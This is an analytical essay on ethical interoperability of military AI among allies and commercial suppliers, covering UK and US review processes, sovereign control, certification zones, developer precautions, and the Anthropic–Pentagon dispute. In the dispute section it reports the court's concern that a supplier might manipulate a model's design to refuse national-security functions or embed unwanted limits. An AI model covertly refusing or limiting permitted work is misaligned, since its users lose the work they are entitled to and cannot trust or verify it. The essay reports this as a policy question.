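Britain has a detailed review process on paper. The Ministry of Defence requires an ethical risk assessment at the start of each AI project and again whenever a material change alters the overall risk. Every use gets a rating that combines the likelihood and impact of the risks remaining after mitigation. The organisation running the project can approve minor and moderate risks, but critical ones go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. Each major branch of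 the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and the branch's board must submit an annual statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence.

A British originator that did all this would have most of what it needed for a certificate. But the cover note calls the directive in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that can't yet comply are supposed to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

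The American evidence is less reassuring. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme, through which the department implements its 2020 principles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, explains that a central office provides policy and guidance, which the military services and agencies carry out. GAO surveyed officials about ten projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", the six priorities the department set in 2021, and that three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The answers about monitoring are particularly important because Danks and Trusilo's solution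 for Project Convergence depends on monitoring.

Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) also reported that the division supporting the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials at the central office told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while it was being restructured, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The same article reports that the department's Responsible AI council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and that 29 of the programme's 64 lines of work were unfinished in April 2026.

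These findings don't show that American reviews generally fail. Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. GAO cautioned that ten projects can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 projects. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a binding instruction. But that makes things worse for an adopter, because an optional review may not have produced the information needed for a certificate.

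The originator may not have that information. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post about GAO's findings, says the Air Force reported a lack of transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics in its industry partners' proprietary models. If so, a contractor could be withholding information the Air Force would need to certify the system to Australia.

GAO carried out its survey in the summer of 2025, before the January 2026 strategy put even more weight on speed. No public evidence shows whether American certificates would be closer to 90% or 60% correct, and an adopter would be unwise to assume the higher figure.

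Under British rules, the officers responsible for Britain's use of foreign AI "must satisfy themselves" that it meets British policy, and they have to provide a statement of ethical assurance. They could use an American certificate as part of their evidence, but they would still have to explain why they believed it.

### Countries that insist on control

France and Australia have produced documents that link ethical AI to sovereign control, but a certificate doesn't give the adopter control. Danks and Trusilo concede that a strong demand for control might exclude a country from their scheme, but argue that it would also rule out any other cooperation involving AI. They think most such demands are narrower and aim to build national capability and reduce dependence. The allies could write those aims into the zone. One country might accept a system only if it had guaranteed continued access,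 and another only if the originator was open about its methods.

The guarantee of access is plausible, since arms contracts can cover continued supply. The condition about methods is much less plausible. Danks and Trusilo proposed self-certification because originators protect their methods, so a zone that required openness about those methods would contain few foreign systems.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose instead that a state treat AI models as replaceable parts inside a structure it owns. The state would decide which model handles each task, when to update or replace a model, which outputs are admissible and who approves an action, and it would keep the logs. Allies could then use different models, provided they standardised how their systems record where information came from, apply constraints, keep audit logs and obtain human authorisation.

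This would give France much more control than a certificate would. It works best when the adopter runs the model itself. If the United States runs the model and sends only a list of targets, French officers can record the list, check it against their own rules and refuse to act on it, but they can't tell which targets a biased model left out. Wei and Shu warn that a human can be nominally in the loop while an outside supplier determines the options. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no test of the design.

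### Describing the zone

One of Danks and Trusilo's worries about disclosure is that the adopter might misunderstand the originator's description. Their own proposal has the same problem. They say that every set of principles permits weather forecasting that "provides appropriate explanations", and presumably satellite-image enhancement that does not bias later uses of the images. Two governments could sign an agreement in those words and still disagree about which explanations are appropriate or what counts as bias.

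In its directive, for example, the UK Ministry of Defence says that explaining an individual decision by a machine-learning system can be difficult or impossible, and that testing and overall performance matter more. A British official could honestly certify that a well-tested system was appropriately explainable, but an ally that expected a reason for each output would disagree.

The allies could try to avoid such words by listing only what systems do, such as forecasting the weather or scheduling repairs, but that list would admit a badly built maintenance tool. To exclude it, the negotiators would have to add conditions about design and testing, which would bring back the disputed words. The British ministry says it cannot produce a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems, because compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does.

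Misunderstandings would also be harder to notice under self-certification than under disclosure. An adopter that receives a description can at least ask about an unclear phrase. Under self-certification, it sees only the originator's verdict and not how the originator interpreted the terms.

Danks and Trusilo can reply that agreeing on a zone takes far less shared language than fully describing every system. Negotiators can discuss particular cases until they understand each other, and they can choose cases so far from the disputed boundary that small differences in meaning don't matter. This reply is convincing for weather forecasts but less so for targeting aids, where allies have the most to gain from an agreement and a small difference over the meaning of "appropriate" could decide whether a system is acceptable.

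### Systems outside the zone

Danks and Trusilo recognise that an organisation may need an ally's system outside any agreed zone, and they leave the problem to future research. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, partly answers it for one case, in which allies with different rules on the use of force share an autonomous weapon system. One ally might require a human to authorise every engagement. Another might let the system attack on its own inside a pre-approved area, and a third might treat the same attack as routine self-defence that needs no specific authorisation. The system may act faster than a commander can intervene, and nobody has settled in advance whose rule applies when it does.

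Oktenli wants each state to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field the system. The system would then follow the most restrictive declared threshold by default, so in this example a human would have to authorise every engagement. It would also log which threshold it applied. The allies would rehearse disagreements in their exercises.

The rule works much like the three-way zone in the invented example, where the allies could share only what all of them accepted. As in that example, the most cautious ally limits everyone else, and requiring human authorisation may remove the speed that made the autonomous system attractive. The other allies might respond by leaving the cautious one off the network. The rule also works only if the allies can rank thresholds from strict to permissive. They can do that with human authorisation, but not easily with bias or traceability,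 where two countries may want different things.

The log could help with ordinary certificates too. If the originator had certified that a human would approve every strike, the adopter could check the log afterwards, provided the originator shared it.

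## Commercial suppliers and international AI governance

Danks and Trusilo argue that ethical interoperability matters wherever one organisation uses another's AI. A few companies now supply advanced AI as a service to businesses, charities and governments, many of which have their own ethical principles.

### Companies that buy AI

In one of Danks and Trusilo's examples, a company uses Microsoft's Azure platform to generate recommendations for its customers. Microsoft has principles for responsible AI, and the methods it offers on Azure presumably satisfy them. But the company needs to know whether those methods satisfy its own principles. A retailer that had promised never to exploit its customers' health worries, for example, would learn little from Microsoft's approval about whether using a method would break that promise.

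Another example is pymetrics, which helps employers screen job applicants. Outside auditors examined whether the company's system followed its own fairness principles. They used the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If half of the male applicants pass, at least 40% of the female applicants should pass. An employer whose principles required equal pass rates would need a different audit and would struggle to conduct it, since even the outside auditors did not see everything.

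Danks and Trusilo conclude that suppliers outside defence also keep secrets that prevent verification, though mostly to protect intellectual property. A purchase contract can require a system to be reliable, but Danks and Trusilo think such terms almost never settle the ethical question.

Two allied ministries could negotiate a Low-EPR zone, but most commercial customers could not, because there are too many of them and each has little bargaining power against a company like Microsoft. Ten suppliers negotiating separately with a thousand customers would need ten thousand agreements. Danks and Trusilo therefore want professional and trade bodies to draw up zones for their sectors. They suggest the engineering association IEEE, the non-profit Partnership on AI and the American National Association of Manufacturers.

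These zones would be non-binding, like many industry standards. A supplier would certify that its product fell inside the zone, and customers could write penalties for fraudulent certificates into their contracts. Danks and Trusilo hope developers would then design products to fit the zones.

This would save a lot of negotiation but make a certificate less informative. If a trade body with a thousand members required unanimity, as allied ministries would, its zone might be almost empty. Majority voting would make the zone bigger, but outvoted members could not assume that a certified product met their principles. They would have to read the zone's conditions and decide for themselves, which is still much easier than negotiating with Microsoft.

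The large suppliers also belong to these bodies. Microsoft, Google and Amazon helped found the Partnership on AI, and they can afford to send staff to every drafting meeting. Their greater bargaining power could therefore affect the zones too.

### What developers owe

The 2022 paper is mainly about the adopter's duties. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024), Trusilo and Danks ask what responsibilities developers have when armed forces or militants use AI built for civilians. They exclude systems designed explicitly for security purposes.

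They argue that people bear some responsibility for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they didn't intend them. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about what will happen. But if a villain has secretly built a machine that kills a stranger whenever you breathe at a certain rate, you aren't to blame for the death.

Trusilo and Danks reject the defense that an AI developer is like a hammer manufacturer, whom nobody blames for an assault. They argue that AI can enhance almost every other technology, and that people in the industry already know how widely armed groups can use it. For example, Palantir, an American software company with many military customers, demonstrated a battlefield assistant based on an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, though there is no evidence that EleutherAI designed the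 model for war. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the military use of trucks and telephones is just as foreseeable. AI differs in how much it could add to an army's capabilities, which is a difference of degree.

The developer's responsibility is *prima facie*, meaning that the developer can reduce or remove it by taking adequate precautions. Trusilo and Danks recommend three:

1. **Capability testing from several perspectives.** Before release, people without military training use the system for conflict-related tasks, and the developer compares their results with those of experts such as experienced commanders. The aim is to find out how much the system helps an amateur.
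2. **Watermarking.** The developer hides a signature in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that investigators who obtain a copy can trace it. A second hidden mark in the model's outputs lets developers check suspicious material through a restricted clearinghouse.
3. **Monitoring and reporting.** The developer watches for conflict-related use and reports it through a system led by government, with input from industry and civil society.

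In their invented example, activists find AI-generated disinformation aimed at an election and report it. A developer recognises its watermark, confirms that the material came from a modified version of its model, restricts access and updates its tests.

In the proposed test, the developer should also include amateurs without AI, because if amateurs with AI perform nearly as well as commanders, the task may simply have been easy. The watermarking proposal was less speculative than Trusilo and Danks thought. They knew of no watermarks in model weights, but Yusuke Uchida and colleagues had demonstrated one in small image-recognition networks in 2017, and the watermark survived further training. However, even a durable watermark helps only after somebody has obtained the model or its output.

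The two papers complement each other. A ministry that buys a commercial model has to determine whether the model meets the ministry's principles, and the developer has to consider what the ministry might do with it. The developer's test results and monitoring records would also be useful evidence for a certificate. But Danks and Trusilo don't explain in either paper what should happen if the developer objects to a use the ministry considers acceptable.

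### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Such a dispute became public in February 2026. Danks and Trusilo wrote both papers before it began, so applying their ideas to it is an extrapolation.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

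Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim".

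But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security functions (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work.

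On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In Danks and Trusilo's terms, Anthropic is the originator and the Pentagon is the adopter. But here the originator had the ethical concern, because a company can approve of its model and still object to particular uses.

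A Low-EPR zone could have separated the disputed uses from the rest. The two sides might have agreed on translation, logistics and software development and excluded surveillance and autonomous weapons, for which the Pentagon could then have sought another supplier. But this would have worked only if the Pentagon had accepted that a supplier's principles could limit how it used the product, which conflicts with its demand for "any lawful use".

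The dispute also complicates two of Danks and Trusilo's assumptions about commercial suppliers. They expect a contractor to certify honestly because it wants to keep its customers, but Anthropic was willing to risk losing a very large customer over its principles. They also expect the supplier to have more bargaining power than the adopter. That is plausible when the adopter is a small business using Azure, but the Pentagon could punish its supplier by restricting the supplier's business with other contractors.

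The 2024 paper gives some support to Anthropic's position. A company that sells a general-purpose model to a defence ministry can easily foresee its use in surveillance and military targeting, so it has a reason to take precautions. Claude only partly fits the paper's scope, since Anthropic has also offered versions built for American national-security customers. But a company that builds for such customers presumably has at least as much responsibility as one whose civilian product they adopt.

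The three recommended precautions don't include restrictions on use, and they would have been little help here. According to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, Anthropic told the appeals court that it can't control how the military uses Claude after deployment. If it also can't monitor that use, it depends on its contract and on what it builds into the model. Reporting would be awkward too, because the government would run the reporting system and also be the customer whose conduct was in question.

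The Pentagon also had a verification problem, because it couldn't be sure that Anthropic would not build unwanted limits into the model. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A certificate from Anthropic would have done little to reassure the Pentagon, which already distrusted the company.

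### NATO's Maven system and European dependence

NATO has itself adopted commercial AI. In March 2025 it bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations. The software combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff with targeting and planning. Maven began as a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to analyse imagery. Trusilo and Danks cite that project as one example of civilian technology in military use.

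NATO can bargain with Palantir on behalf of 32 countries, which gives it much more influence than a small ally has alone, like the trade bodies that Danks and Trusilo want to use in the commercial world. But a French officer who acts on a recommendation from Palantir's Maven system still has to follow French policy. NATO's purchase of Maven took six months from the statement of requirements to the contract, which left little time for every ally to review the system against its own principles.

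It also made European allies more dependent on an American supplier. Palantir works for the Pentagon as well, so a decision in Washington about which AI models contractors may use could change the software that Palantir offers to NATO. The guarantee of continued access that Danks and Trusilo suggest would not fully solve this, because Palantir could promise to keep supplying its product but not that the US government would never interfere.

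The appeals court's reasoning could also strengthen the French case for sovereign control. If the Pentagon can reasonably fear that an American company will alter a model against its wishes, a European ministry has at least as much reason to, because the company is outside the ministry's jurisdiction and the US government could also pressure the company.

### Agreements on principles

Most international agreements on military AI so far consist of principles. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The declaration is not legally binding and closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 principles.

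A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has lost support from the major powers. About sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

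European allies also face differences between NATO's and the European Union's approaches to AI. NATO's principles are policy commitments about defence, while the EU's AI Act is binding law that exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a company sells the same model to a bank and a defence ministry, the Act can apply to the bank's use but not to the ministry's.

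Danks and Trusilo left the relationship between their zones and risk-based laws such as the AI Act to future research. The two classify systems differently. The Act treats civilian software that helps decide promotions as high-risk, but Danks and Trusilo consider it relatively harmless, though ethically doubtful. Aegis falls outside the Act. A defence ministry could still benefit from the Act, because a supplier that has documented a high-risk civilian product could show the ministry the same documents.

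Civilian AI governance has many rules but too little agreement. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report for a Montreal research centre, cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards. They want to make regulations more consistent and help technical systems connect. One of their four roadmaps, for standards bodies and international organisations, includes a phase that would make certification and assurance "the Unifying Layer".

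Danks and Trusilo also rely on certificates, but for a different purpose. Faveri and colleagues want to reduce the differences between sets of rules, and their lessons from other industries include agreeing on definitions early and building trust through verification. Danks and Trusilo expect the differences to remain, so a trade body following their advice would probably do better to add a list of agreed cases to an existing certification scheme than to publish another standard.

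### What agreement on cases would add

An agreement on specific cases could settle whether an Australian commander should accept an American target recommendation. A declaration that systems should have well-defined uses and adequate safeguards is too general to settle this. The agreement might allow allies to share enhanced satellite images freely, but require the adopter to be able to monitor any system that selects targets. Negotiators would also discover their disagreements about words such as "adequate" before an operation begins.

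A zone also needs far fewer participants, because two countries can agree on one without waiting for 85 to reach consensus. The United States declined to sign the declaration in A Coruña, but it could still agree on a zone with Britain or Australia.

Zones are easier to negotiate because countries remain free to build anything for national use, but that freedom also limits what zones can achieve. A country could keep every weapon its allies objected to, as long as it didn't ask them to use the weapon or its outputs. People who want to prohibit certain autonomous weapons would therefore still need a treaty or national laws.

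The proposal also relies on allies' incentives to cooperate honestly, which rivals may lack. The United States and China don't plan to fight together, so neither has much reason to certify a targeting system to the other, or to trust the other's certificate. Arms-control agreements between rivals have often relied on inspections instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets international inspectors visit chemical plants. Military AI would be harder to inspect, because a country could change the software as soon as the inspectors left.
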